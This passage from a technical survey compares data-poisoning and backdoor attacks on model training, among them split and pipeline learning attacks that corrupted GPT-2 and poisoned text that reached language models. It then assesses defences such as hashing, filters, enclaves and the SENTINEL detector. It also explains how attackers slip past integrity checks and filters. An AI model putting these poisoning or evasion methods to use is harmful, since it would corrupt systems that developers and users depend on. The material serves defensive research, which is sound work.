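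A hostile server that continues to run its layers after training also has limited use for a backdoor, because it can change its output for any input it chooses, much as the triggerless attacker in vertical split learning replaces its embedding. A backdoor is more useful if the server must hand its layers over to the clients, or if the backdoor is meant for an outsider who can only submit images.

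## What each attack must know, and what ignorance of the architecture costs

A worker who sends zeros through a pipeline needs to know almost nothing about the model, whereas a hostile server that plants a backdoor in its clients receives their labels and runs most of the network itself. The table compares what the main attacks require. "Own layers" are those the attacker runs as a participant in joint training.

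| Attack | What the attacker writes to | Data | Labels | Architecture and weights | Timing | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced images, Al-qudah and colleagues | Stored images | What the images show | None | None | Between epochs | General damage |
| Reordered data, Shumailov and colleagues | Order of the examples | Records all of it | Reads them | None, uses a surrogate | One epoch or many | General damage, or a weaker backdoor |
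| Accumulative poisoning, Pang and colleagues | Batches or gradients | Incoming data | Reads them | Current weights | Many updates | Sudden collapse |
| Poisoned feature vectors | Feature store | All stored features | All | Type of classifier (untested) | Once, before the classifier trains | General damage |
| Poisoned replay records, Ariffin and colleagues | Records and their labels | Meaning of the features | Rewrites them | None | While records are in the store | Forgetting or a backdoor |
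| False class scores, Tang and colleagues | Own predictions | Own examples | List of classes | Own model | Every round | General damage |
| FooBaR, Breier and colleagues | ReLU outputs | Watches the images | Class of each image | Location of a layer, later some weights | During training | Backdoor |
| False pipeline messages, Dolatabadi and colleagues, Lu and colleagues | Activations or gradients | None | None | Size of a message | Any step | General damage |
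| Altered pipeline stage, Ersoy and colleagues | Weights of one stage | Own examples of the backdoor | None | Base model, layers in the stage | Throughout fine-tuning | Backdoor |
| VILLAIN | Own embeddings | Own features | One sample, infers more | Own layers | Training and use | Backdoor |
| Triggerless attack, Liu and colleagues | Own embeddings | Own features | One sample of each class | Own layers | Use only | Chosen predictions |
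| MISA | Own activations and weights | Own examples | Own | Clients' layers, honest clients' weights | Every round | General damage |
| *Chronic Poisoning* | Gradients returned to clients | Similar images | Receives them | Own layers | Later rounds | Backdoor |

An attacker with "none" in the architecture column still has to know how the software stores or sends the numbers.

### Why an attacker would want to do without the architecture

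An attack that ignores the architecture keeps working when the victim changes the model. Al-qudah and colleagues ran the same code against three classifiers, so replacing DenseNet with Xception would not have stopped the attack. A pipeline worker that sends zeros only has to change how many it sends. An attacker who relies on particular weights may have to start again each time the victim retrains.

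Ignoring the architecture also saves computation. Someone who poisons images for an unknown network usually crafts them on surrogate networks, which can be slow. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) reports that an earlier method, the convex polytope attack, took about 17 GPU-hours to craft five images for a single target, not counting the time to train the 18 surrogates. The iris attack only copies pixels, which ordinary malware could do.

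An attacker who waits until training has begun also avoids any checks the developer made on the dataset beforehand. Such checks can work, but they may remove clean data too. Deep k-NN, for example, compares each training image's features with those of its nearest neighbours and removes images whose labels don't fit. Aghakhani and colleagues found that it stopped their attack completely only when it removed 5% of the training data, although just 1% was poisoned. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned text that survived 11 defences applied to the dataset and affected several families of language model.

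Intermediate values don't have to look like real inputs, which Zhao and colleagues list as an advantage of attacking vertical split learning. This is also why poisoned feature vectors did so much more damage than plausible images.

### What attackers who can alter only inputs pay

Feature collision makes a poison image's features match the target's. This often fails on an unseen network, because each network arranges features differently. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) therefore relaxes the requirement with a convex polytope attack, in which several poison images from one class surround the target in feature space.

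The method relies on the classifier being linear, which means that the difference between the scores of two classes is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If "ship" scores higher than "frog" for every poison image, it also scores higher for any weighted average of their features. For example, if the difference is 1 for one poison image and 3 for another, it is 2 for a target whose features are halfway between theirs. The target can therefore be some distance from every poison image and still get the wrong label.

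To find suitable images $p_1,\dots,p_k$ without the victim's network, the attacker uses $m$ surrogates, whose features are $f_1,\dots,f_m$, and minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f_i(t)-\sum_{j} c_j^{(i)} f_i(p_j)\big\|_2^2}{\|f_i(t)\|_2^2}.$$

Here $t$ is the target image. For each surrogate, the coefficients $c_j^{(i)}$ are non-negative and add up to 1. A limit on the change to each pixel keeps the poison images close to the originals.

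Zhu and colleagues altered five ships in a fine-tuning set of 500 CIFAR-10 images so that one particular frog would be classified as a ship, and repeated this for 50 frogs. Their 18 surrogate models came from six architectures, and the eight victim models included two architectures the attacker had not used. When the victim trained only its last layer, the attack succeeded about half the time or more against most victims, while feature collision never succeeded more than 50% of the time.

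The attack was harder when the victim trained all its layers, and poison images designed only for the last layer almost never worked. Knowing the architecture did not guarantee success. The attack failed every time on ResNet-50, although the surrogates included that architecture, and did best on ResNet-18, which they did not include. Designing the images for several layers at once raised success above 60% on every architecture among the surrogates. GoogLeNet, which was not among them in this test and differs more from them, remained very difficult to poison.

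These surrogates had an unrealistic advantage because they were trained on the same images as the victim. When Aghakhani and colleagues used surrogates whose training images did not overlap with the victim's, both the convex polytope attack and their own method succeeded only 20 to 25% of the time. Their method fixes every coefficient at $1/k$, which puts the target near the centre of the poison images and makes the calculation about ten times faster. Its success rate also varied with the choice of classes, from 47.25% for frogs and ships to an average of 40.83% over all 90 pairs of classes.

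*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) compared the attacks under common rules. The attacker received one trained network and used it to craft poison images. The victim then trained a new last layer on either that network or one of two networks with different architectures. The table gives the success rates.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, unseen networks | TinyImageNet, known network | TinyImageNet, unseen networks |
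|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

These drops probably overstate how much not knowing the architecture weakens an attack. The attacker also loses access to the weights, and the benchmark allows only one surrogate for methods designed to use many. The benchmark also limits pixel changes to less than a third of what Zhu and colleagues allowed. For an attacker with many surrogates but none of the victim's data, the rate of 20 to 25% is a better guide, at least when the victim trains only the last layer.

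*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites the benchmark as a reason to study only attackers with full knowledge. Even with that knowledge, success varied greatly with the target. One attack on images of planes succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but less than 40% of the time for about one in six combinations of image and wrong class.

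BlackCard, introduced in *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Guo and Liu, 2020), seems to avoid most of this disadvantage. It uses one pre-trained surrogate instead of many. The attacker first trains a copy of the surrogate to give a target image $t$ the label of a base image $b$. The next step is to find a poison image that resembles $b$ to a human and gets $b$'s label from the altered copy, but has features close to those of $t$ and far from those of $b$. The attacker must know the task and the names of the classes, but not the victim's architecture, weights or training images.

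A single poison image succeeded at least 98% of the time on five of six tasks and 10.4% of the time on CIFAR-10. With several poison images, success reached 100% on all six. However, the target in these tests was a plain black card, which belongs to none of the classes. This makes the attack easier than getting a network to classify a frog as a ship, because the poison doesn't have to override a correct classification. Guo and Liu also show examples with other targets, but these don't establish a success rate.

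BlackCard's success also depends on how accurate the surrogate is relative to the victim. On MNIST, when the surrogate had 97.84% accuracy and the victim 83.24%, the poisoned victim gave the wrong label a confidence of only 8.21%. When the two networks swapped roles, the confidence was 99.13%. Guo and Liu recommend a surrogate no better than the victim, which they consider easy to arrange because users tend to choose the best model available. The attacker therefore needs some idea of the victim's accuracy, even without knowing its architecture.

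### What an attacker gains by acting at every step

Another disadvantage of poisoning images in advance is that the attacker cannot adjust them as the network learns. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) ranks attackers by what they know and how freely they can act. A restricted attacker can only insert valid data once, before training. At every training step, a freer attacker can insert new data, and a still freer one can send arbitrary embeddings or gradients. According to the paper, earlier attacks had reduced neural networks to random guessing only with false gradients, never with poisoned data.

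Bouaziz and colleagues suspected that this was partly because gradient attackers act at every step. They therefore gave a data poisoner the same opportunity. At each step, the attacker knows the current weights and has images similar to the training data, but does not see the current batch. It first calculates a harmful gradient. In the most successful version, called Little is Enough, this is

$$g^{*} = \bar{g} - z\,\sigma,$$

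where $\bar{g}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradients on the attacker's own images, and $z$ sets the size of the shift. The attacker then searches for images and labels whose average gradient is as close as possible to $g^{*}$, and adds them to the batch.

An image that produces exactly the gradient the attacker wants may not exist. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the network in the main experiments had 1.6 million weights, so most gradients don't correspond to any image. Even so, with 1% of each batch poisoned and a simple optimizer, three of four training runs collapsed. Every poison image had valid pixel values. Two other versions of the attack, which tried to reverse the direction of training or stall it, at most slowed training slightly with 1% poisoned.

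Restricting the attacker to images still weakened the attack considerably. With the Adam optimizer, false gradients making up 1% of the batch reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing. Poison images at the same rate lowered the best accuracy only from 67.1% to about 66.3%. At 20%, Little is Enough lowered it to 62.1% and delayed the peak from epoch 4 to epoch 22. The attack also weakened as Bouaziz and colleagues narrowed the allowed images from arbitrary values to valid pixels, and then to images close to real ones. This supports the idea that an attacker who writes intermediate values directly benefits from not having to produce plausible inputs.

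The experiments provide less evidence about timing. Bouaziz and colleagues did not report the same attack with a single intervention, so the collapse could be due to repeated access, knowledge of the weights, or both. The amount of poison also differs, since an attacker who supplies new images for 1% of each batch over 50 epochs adds about half as many poison images as there are clean ones in the dataset. Bouaziz and colleagues call their threat model impractical for now and suggest testing the attack with fewer interventions and with surrogates in place of the real weights.

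Two other attacks described earlier help separate the effect of repeated access from that of knowing the weights. Al-qudah and colleagues also intervened repeatedly, but without the weights, and barely lowered the F-score. Shumailov and colleagues didn't have the weights either, but reduced a classifier almost to guessing by controlling the order of all the data. Repeated access can therefore be enough for severe damage if the attacker controls most of the training data. Knowing the weights seems to let an attacker do similar damage while controlling a much smaller share.

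### Breaking a model and steering it

Damaging a model blindly is much easier than making it do something specific. Almost any values that destroy information about the input are enough for general damage, whereas a backdoor has to connect one signal with one outcome. In the table, replaced images and false pipeline messages are the only attacks that need neither labels nor another party's layers or weights, and both cause only general damage. Every backdoor requires labels or, for the altered pipeline stage, the base model and knowledge of how the organizer divided it.

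Attackers more often lack knowledge of the labels than of the architecture. An attacker who can rewrite labels can plant a backdoor in almost any classifier, as in BadNets. Ariffin and colleagues made the same approach work on replay records without access to the network's parameters. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports a backdoor that still worked when the attacker's surrogate model differed from the victim in architecture and optimizer.

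VILLAIN is a harder case, because its attacker can neither see nor change the labels and doesn't know the server's model. The attacker infers labels from the gradients the server returns, so it doesn't need a surrogate model. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes a more complex method, in which the attacker starts with made-up labels and trains a surrogate of the label holder's model to infer the real ones.

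VILLAIN shows that an attack can be precise without knowledge of the victim's architecture, but the attacker still needs one labelled sample and continual feedback. The attack may be unreliable, since it did no better than a useless trigger on CIFAR-10 in BVBench. BackSplitVFL usually succeeded there, also without access to the server's model, but it starts with several labelled samples rather than one. According to Zhao and colleagues, it also adapts its trigger to the target class, whereas VILLAIN uses the same kind of trigger for every class. Either difference could explain the gap, but ignorance of the server's architecture cannot, since both attackers lacked that knowledge.

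### Whether write access already permits something worse

Someone who can rewrite training data on a server may also be able to rewrite the model or the training code, and so have little reason to attack the data. Al-qudah and colleagues cite a study of 19 networks in which most had at least one parameter where a single flipped bit caused an accuracy loss of over 90%, far more damage than their own attack did. An attacker could also plant FooBaR's backdoor by editing the code, without any hardware faults.

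This is a serious objection when one account can write to everything, as on a small company's training server. It is particularly strong against the iris attack, which assumes write access to the stored images without explaining how the attacker gets it. The objection is weaker when data and models are stored separately. A feature store may belong to another team or an outside supplier, and permission to write to it may not include permission to change the weights. None of the experiments shows how often organizations separate these permissions.

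Neither poisoning data nor editing weights is clearly harder to detect. An owner would notice a 90% loss of accuracy at once and could restore an earlier copy of the model, but attackers can also edit weights discreetly, as Qi and colleagues did with their backdoor. Poisoned data does last longer, because if the owner discards a damaged model and trains a new one from the same altered store, the new model learns from the poison too, whereas an edit to the old weights is gone.

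The objection mostly fails in joint training. A pipeline worker can change its own stage but cannot access the other stages or the organizer's code, and an insurer that supplies embeddings cannot edit the lender's model. Both can affect the rest of the network only through the messages they send, and Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that current pipeline frameworks such as SWARM pass those messages on without verifying them.

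## Protecting stored training data and memory

If a developer records the contents of an image or feature vector before training, they can detect any later change by comparing the stored data with that record, as long as the attacker can't alter the record or the comparison too. This makes stored data easier to protect than a layer's freshly computed activations, which have no earlier record and can be checked exactly only by computing them again.

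### Hashing the stored examples

A cryptographic hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second image with the same hash as the first. Before training, the developer computes a hash for each record:

$$h_i = H(i \,\|\, y_i \,\|\, x_i),$$

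where $i$ is the record's position in the store, $y_i$ its label, $x_i$ the stored image or features, and $\|$ means that the items are joined together.

Including the position and label in each hash matters because the iris attack replaces stored images between epochs. Its whole-image version copies in a genuine training image, which Al-qudah and colleagues say makes the replacement hard to blacklist. If the developer hashed only the images and checked them against an unordered list, every such replacement would pass. If the hash also covers the position, the copied image's hash won't match the one recorded for its new position.

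The developer then puts the hashes where the attacker cannot write. For about 33,000 iris images they take up roughly 1 MB. For larger datasets, a Merkle tree reduces what needs protection to a single hash. The software joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. For four records the root is

$$r = H\big(H(h_1 \| h_2) \,\|\, H(h_3 \| h_4)\big).$$

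Changing any record changes the root hash, so the other hashes in the tree can stay on the training server. Checking one of 33,000 images against the root takes at most 16 of those hashes.

Before each epoch, the software hashes the stored records again and compares the results with the earlier hashes. It should also check the number of records, because an attacker may add some, as in the experiments with poisoned feature vectors. If anything differs, it stops training or restores the records from a clean copy.

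This would catch both versions of the iris attack before the network trained on any altered image. Checking only some of the images would probably be enough to detect it. At the attack's weakest setting, which replaces 5% of the images, a check of 100 random images would miss the attack only 0.6% of the time ($0.95^{100}$). But if an attacker altered five of the 33,000 images, the same check would find one of them only 1.5% of the time, so a developer worried about targeted poisoning has to check every record.

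A full check takes little computing time. One processor core with built-in SHA-256 instructions hashes about 1.5 GB per second. ImageNet's 1.28 million compressed images take up about 147 GB, so one core would need about 100 seconds per epoch, and 16 cores would need about six seconds if the storage could keep up. A cache of the same images decoded to 224 × 224 pixels with 32-bit numbers would take up about 770 GB and need almost nine minutes on one core. Saved features are much smaller, and hashing 2,048 features for each of 50,000 images takes less than a third of a second.

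### When hashing fails

If the hashes are on the training server, malware that can rewrite an image can usually rewrite its hash too. Signing the hashes with a key kept on another machine prevents this, because the attacker can't produce a valid signature for the new hash. But malware with full control of the server could also change the checking software so that it always reports a match, so the check is only reliable if it runs somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

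An attacker who knows when the check runs can also replace the images just after it and restore the originals before the next one. Every check would then succeed, although every epoch used altered images. It is safer for the data loader to check each record as it reads it, using the in-memory copy it is about to pass on. This also avoids reading the whole dataset twice. An attacker who can write to the loader's memory could still alter the image after the check.

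Random augmentation makes tampering harder to detect, because a cropped or rotated image is supposed to differ from the stored one. The developer can check the image before augmentation, but this doesn't protect the augmented image. If the software derives its random choices from a recorded seed, a second machine can repeat the augmentation for a sample of images and compare the results. This takes extra computation, and small differences between software versions could cause false alarms.

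Checking hashes would not detect attacks that leave every record intact. Shumailov and colleagues damaged a classifier by reordering genuine training examples, and an insider who chooses which stored examples a network replays does not need to alter them either. To detect such attacks, a developer would also have to record and check the order or selection of examples.

A hash shows that a record has not changed since it was hashed, but not that it was correct then. A malicious client in federated distillation can send false class scores, and the server will store them with a valid hash. A signed provenance record, which lists where each item came from and who changed it, would at least let the server trace the scores to that client.

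### Filters that look for poison

Dataset filters are designed to detect examples that were poisoned before they arrived. Two of the best-known, spectral signatures and activation clustering, examine the features that a trained network produces for each class.

Spectral signatures look for examples that deviate in a common direction. If $f_i$ is the feature vector of an example, $\bar{f}$ the average for its class, and $v$ the direction in which the class varies most, the example's score is

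$$s_i = \big(v \cdot (f_i - \bar{f})\big)^2 .$$

One filter scores examples by their features and removes those with the highest scores. Images with the same trigger often score high because their features shift in the same way. Activation clustering splits the examples in each class into two groups by their last-layer activations and flags the smaller group as poisoned.

Neither method can help against the iris attack if it runs only before training, because the store is still clean then. Running it again before every epoch may not work either, since activation clustering assumes that poisoned examples are the minority. When the attacker replaces 20% of the images after each epoch, the altered share reaches 59% after four rounds. If the method still separated the two groups, it would flag the clean images. NIST suggests a more useful combination, filtering the dataset first and then protecting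 the result with provenance records and integrity checks.

Filters also miss some poison that is present from the start. NIST notes that they work better when the attacker controls a large share of the data, and that both of these methods failed against backdoors in malware classifiers when the poisoned examples had correct labels. It also cites a theoretical result that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without making assumptions about the attack.

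A recent method uses a few examples that an expert has already inspected. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start from 22 images in CIFAR-10, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A separate network, trained on a different dataset, turns every image into a feature vector. SAGE then estimates how likely image $i$ is to be poisoned by comparing its vector $z_i$ with the vectors $z_j$ of the inspected images:

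$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)}} .$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, and $\tau$ sets how much more weight the closest images get. The filter removes image $i$ if $\hat{g}_i$ is at least 0.5.

Suppose $\tau$ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.5 to all 20 clean examples. SAGE removes the image if its similarity to each of the two poisons is at least about 0.68, because each poison then has ten times the weight of a clean example. One of the paper's tables gives $\tau$ as about 13, but another gives 3.5 for what seems to be the same configuration. With 3.5, the required similarity would be above 1, which is impossible, so the filter's behavior depends heavily on $\tau$.

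On CIFAR-10, SAGE found on average at least 480 of 500 poison images made by feature collision, bullseye polytope or a third attack that needs no trigger, and cut the attack success rate to 5% or less. It removed 1.5 to 2% of the dataset, and a third to a half of the removed images were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only about half of the bullseye polytope poisons but cut that attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Training the separate network took half an hour, and filtering 50,000 images then took four minutes.

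It worked less well against backdoors. The table shows the attack success rate after each filter when 1% of CIFAR-10 images carried a trigger but had correct labels. The three attacks named "Wicked" make the backdoor more effective by selecting which images to poison. SPECTRE is a refinement of spectral signatures, and FLARE examines activations from all hidden layers.

| Attack | No filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
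|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 7.0% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 10.2% | 46.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 7.2% | 34.0% |
| *Clean accuracy* | 94.5–95.2% | 90.2–94.7% | 90.5–94.3% | 45.9–55.1% | 92.8–94.9% |

Activation clustering nearly eliminated one backdoor and had almost no effect on the other three. FLARE stopped most of the attacks but ruined the classifier. SAGE offered the best compromise, but a backdoor still worked 46% of the time, which is dangerous.

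SAGE also needs someone to find the first poisons, which is hard. Han and colleagues cite a test in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poison images with altered features and correct labels. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against attackers who make their poison images differ from one another, or with a poison in the set of supposedly clean examples.

A score that depends only on what an image looks like, not on its label, would probably do little against the whole-image version of the iris attack, because a genuine eye image copied under another person's name gets the same score as the original. Comparing each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours, as Deep k-NN does, suits this attack better, at least while most labels are still correct.

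### Protecting the memory itself

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that reveal when a value has changed by accident. Server memory typically adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets it correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three or more flips can go unnoticed. Error correction makes Rowhammer attacks harder, but some of the flips that Lin and colleagues caused with *GPUThor* got past it. On the A6000, the workstation card they attacked in 2025, turning on error correction slows some models by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of the memory.

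Error correction does not protect against malware that overwrites an image through ordinary writes. The hardware calculates new check bits for whatever a program writes, so the altered image looks valid. A cryptographic hash can detect the change because the correct value is stored elsewhere and doesn't change with the data.

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, protects a program and its data from malware on the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and stops other software, including the operating system, from changing it. Through attestation, it can also produce a signed statement of which program is running inside. Nvidia's data-center GPUs have supported trusted execution since the H100. If the hash check and the training both run inside the enclave, malware outside it cannot switch off the check or alter an image afterwards. The enclave still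 has to check data that arrives from outside, because it protects any data it receives, even if that data is already poisoned.

The hardware has to encrypt data moving between the processor and the GPU, so the slowdown depends mostly on how much data moves. For language models answering typical queries on an H100, the slowdown is below 7%. Training on large images moves more data for each calculation, so it could slow down more.

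Enclaves are less reliable against someone who can open the server. In 2024, the BadRAM attack used about $10 of equipment to make memory modules misreport their size, which broke the protection on AMD processors until AMD updated its firmware. In October 2025, TEE.fail extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves using a device that cost less than $1,000 and sat between the processor and its memory. With stolen attestation keys, an attacker could fake the proof that a program was running securely, including on an Nvidia GPU. Malware alone can't carry out TEE.fail, but an insider at a data center might be able to.

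### Permissions, fresh copies and loss curves

The iris attack requires write access to the stored images, but training usually only needs to read them. One account can therefore create the cache, and another can run the training with read-only access. This separation takes almost no effort and stops an attacker who has compromised only the training program. It doesn't stop an attacker with administrator rights, and it is harder to apply to a replay store, which the training program has to update.

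Reloading the data from a clean source before each epoch prevents altered images from accumulating. If the iris attacker replaced 20% of the images after every reload, the altered share would average 18% over ten epochs instead of 55%. Fetching the 147 GB of ImageNet over a 10-gigabit network takes about two minutes, and the server must also decode the images again. Checking the hashes of the local copy and reloading only damaged records is more effective and requires less data transfer and decoding.

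Monitoring the loss takes even less computation, since training calculates it anyway. But it would have caught only the stronger versions of the iris attack, because the loss still fell after a single round of replacement. A developer could also measure the loss on a small set of verified images stored elsewhere. If the loss rose on the stored training data but not on the verified images, the data would be a more likely cause than the network.

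The speed at which a model's performance changes is a poor guide to the cause. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, suggests that slow changes usually come from natural shifts in the data, while abrupt ones are more likely to be attacks. That may be a reasonable first guess for a model in use, but the iris attack builds up over several epochs, and the attack by Pang and colleagues keeps accuracy nearly normal until the final step.

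### What official guidance asks for

The NSA guidance covers most of these defences. It recommends hashing data in storage and in transit, signing the original dataset and every revision, and keeping a signed, append-only ledger of changes. It also recommends access controls and secure enclaves. If a developer resizes or crops an image and keeps the result, the new version should become a separate entry with the change documented. The agencies published the guidance in May 2025. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

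The guidance tells developers to check the database's certificate when they access it for a training run, and to abort the training and audit the whole database if the check fails. It does not mention checking again between epochs, although a run can last for weeks. A developer could follow this procedure exactly and still miss the iris attack, which begins after the first epoch. Repeated checks would fit the guidance's more general aim that nobody should be able to compromise data after it enters an AI system.

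NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks recommends access controls, filtering, provenance records and integrity checks against poisoning. For data collected from the web, it advises publishers to provide hashes so that anyone who downloads the data can verify it. This check covers the download but not the copies that training makes later. NIST leaves attacks on the computers that run AI systems to conventional cybersecurity, so malware that rewrites a training cache belongs partly to that field and partly to machine learning security.

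The European standards body ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in December 2025. The standard requires developers to identify suitable access controls for data and training pipelines, and to separate development environments from other systems. It recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. Developers must publish hashes for model components they share with others, but the standard does not require hashes for training data. It asks developers to document where and when they obtained public data, so that they can later find out whether a reported poisoning attack affected them.

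The US agency NIST is still preparing more detailed controls. In a January outline, NIST (2026) proposes giving each user, service and pipeline only the access it needs, and lists process isolation, provenance records and automatic responses to failed integrity checks as possible additions. NIST planned to publish a full draft for comment during 2026 and final versions in 2027, but the project's page, titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* since the project was renamed in October 2026, still lists the outline as the latest draft.

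## Verifying activations in pipeline training

The only exact way to check a newly computed activation is to compute it again. In pipeline training, the machine that does this needs the same layers and input, so the check takes a lot of computing resources. Methods that use fewer resources either check only whether a message looks normal or recompute a step only when two machines report different results for it.

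### Copying the previous stage's layers

Lu and colleagues, who published the first attack on pipeline training, also tested a defence based on recomputation. Each stage holds a copy of the previous stage's layers. Stage 4, for example, sends stage 5 its output and the input it reports having received. Stage 5 runs its copy of stage 4's layers on that input and raises an alarm if the result differs from stage 4's output.

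Stage 4 could get around this by inventing an input and computing the correct output for it. Stage 3 therefore also sends its output directly to stage 5, which can check what stage 4 really received. The backward pass has the same checks in the opposite direction.

An alarm from stage 5 could mean that stage 4 cheated, that stage 3 sent different values to its two recipients, or that stage 5 is lying. Lu and colleagues rule out the second possibility by sending all messages through a trusted central server. After an alarm, the server skips stages 4 and 5 and passes stage 3's output straight to stage 6, so the iteration does not have to restart.

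Lu and colleagues tested a malicious stage that reversed the signs of its activations in half of all iterations. The defence prevented a collapse on all four language models and both datasets. For GPT-2 on OpenWebText, perplexity was 2,435.17 without the defence and 36.56 with it, compared with 53.41 in clean training. The clean models had probably overfitted, so it is unclear how close the defence comes to well-tuned training. Lu and colleagues did not report how many false messages the checks caught.

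They acknowledge that the copies take up GPU memory and slow down training, but give no figures. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that using half of the workers to check the other half would cut throughput from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second. The second figure is exactly half the first, so it was calculated, not measured. Recomputing a random sample would take less computation, but if the organizer checked 1% of messages, an attacker would send about 100 false ones before being caught, and some attacks ruin training within a few iterations.

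The scheme also relies on neighbouring stages not colluding. If the same attacker controls stages 4 and 5, stage 5 can leave mismatches unreported. Stage 5's copy of stage 4 must also always have the same weights as the original, but Lu and colleagues do not explain how stage 5 gets stage 4's updates. If stage 5 accepts them without checking, stage 4 can alter its weights and still pass every comparison.

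### How SENTINEL checks a message

SENTINEL, the detector that Dolatabadi and colleagues propose, repeats none of the workers' calculations. It places trusted computers, called verifiers, between the stages, and every message passes through them. A verifier compares each activation vector with a running average for the same stage:

$$m_t = \beta\,m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{h}_t .$$

Here $\bar{h}_t$ is the average of the vectors that the stage's workers send at step $t$, excluding suspicious ones. With $\beta = 0.9$, the newest step supplies a tenth of the running average. The verifier keeps a second running average for activation gradients, with $\beta = 0.8$.

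Each worker processes different text, so an honest vector never matches the average exactly. The verifier measures the distance between them in four ways:

- the average absolute difference
- the average squared difference after scaling both vectors to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1
- the share of numbers whose signs differ
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the numbers onto random directions and compares how they are spread.

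To decide what is normal, the verifier keeps the distances it accepted over the last 100 steps. Let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ be the values below which 25%, 50% and 75% of them lie. A new distance $\Gamma$ is suspicious if

$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3 - q_1).$$

The difference $q_3 - q_1$ is the interquartile range, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. For activations, $k$ usually starts at 1.5, and the software adjusts it to keep the share of false alarms near a chosen target. One suspicious distance out of the four is enough to flag a worker.

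Suppose the vectors have four numbers and the running average is $(1.0, -2.0, 0.5, 3.0)$. A worker sends $(1.2, -1.8, 0.4, 2.6)$, so the average absolute difference is

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4}{4} = 0.225 .$$

If the quartiles are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and $k$ is 1.5, distances between 0.10 and 0.40 are normal and the message passes this test. A vector of zeros has a distance of 1.625 and fails. An exact copy of the running average also fails, because its distance of zero is below 0.10.

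A false activation also makes honest workers at later stages send unusual values. When a verifier flags a worker, it therefore signals the later verifiers to attribute any further anomalies in that batch to the earlier stage and to leave the batch out of their statistics. The later workers still process the batch, but in the backward pass the verifiers replace the affected gradients with the running average.

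In a version for SWARM, which sends each batch to any available worker, the verifiers send zeros instead. This made training more stable, probably because a weight gradient also depends on the incoming activation, which is still false, and only a zero gradient cancels that activation's effect completely.

SENTINEL bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if a distance is about 100 times over the limit. It removes one violation from a worker's count after 100 consecutive steps of normal behavior. If more than half of the workers at a stage are flagged at the same time, the verifier treats this as a change in training itself and clears the flags.

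### Detection results

Dolatabadi and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged workers that were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious workers that were flagged). The table shows results for their main 0.6-billion-parameter model on C4, with two of the eight workers malicious at each stage open to attackers. Clean training without SENTINEL gave a validation loss of 3.821.

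| Manipulation | F1, activations attacked | Loss, activations attacked | F1, gradients attacked | Loss, gradients attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 100% | 3.809 | 100% | 3.829 |
| Random values | 100% | 3.827 | 100% | 3.818 |
| All signs reversed | 100% | 3.824 | 0% | 3.893 |
| 1% of signs reversed | 100% | 3.825 | 0% | 3.990 |
| 30% of signs reversed | 94.1% | 3.841 | 0% | 3.944 |
| Added noise | 88.0% | 3.830 | 100% | 3.828 |
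| Delay of 100 steps | 94.1% | 3.841 | 100% | 3.826 |
| Matched noise, 99% | 100% | 3.826 | 88.4% | 3.943 |

SENTINEL detected activation attacks with an F1 of 88% to 100%, and the loss stayed close to that of clean training. SENTINEL usually banned an attacker after six or seven steps, about as fast as the five-violation rule allows. It did less well on FineWeb, another collection of web text. F1 was 67.6% when attackers reversed 10% of the signs in their activations, because about half of the flagged workers were honest.

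SENTINEL missed every attacker that only changed the signs of gradients, probably because activation gradients average close to zero. A vector and its negative are equally far from zero, so reversing a gradient barely changes its distance from the average. Activations have averages further from zero, so reversing them increases that distance.

Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the harm from undetected attacks as limited, which is fair compared with the losses of 7 or more that other attacks caused without a defence. Still, a rise in loss from 3.821 to 3.990 takes perplexity from about 46 to 54, a noticeable drop in quality.

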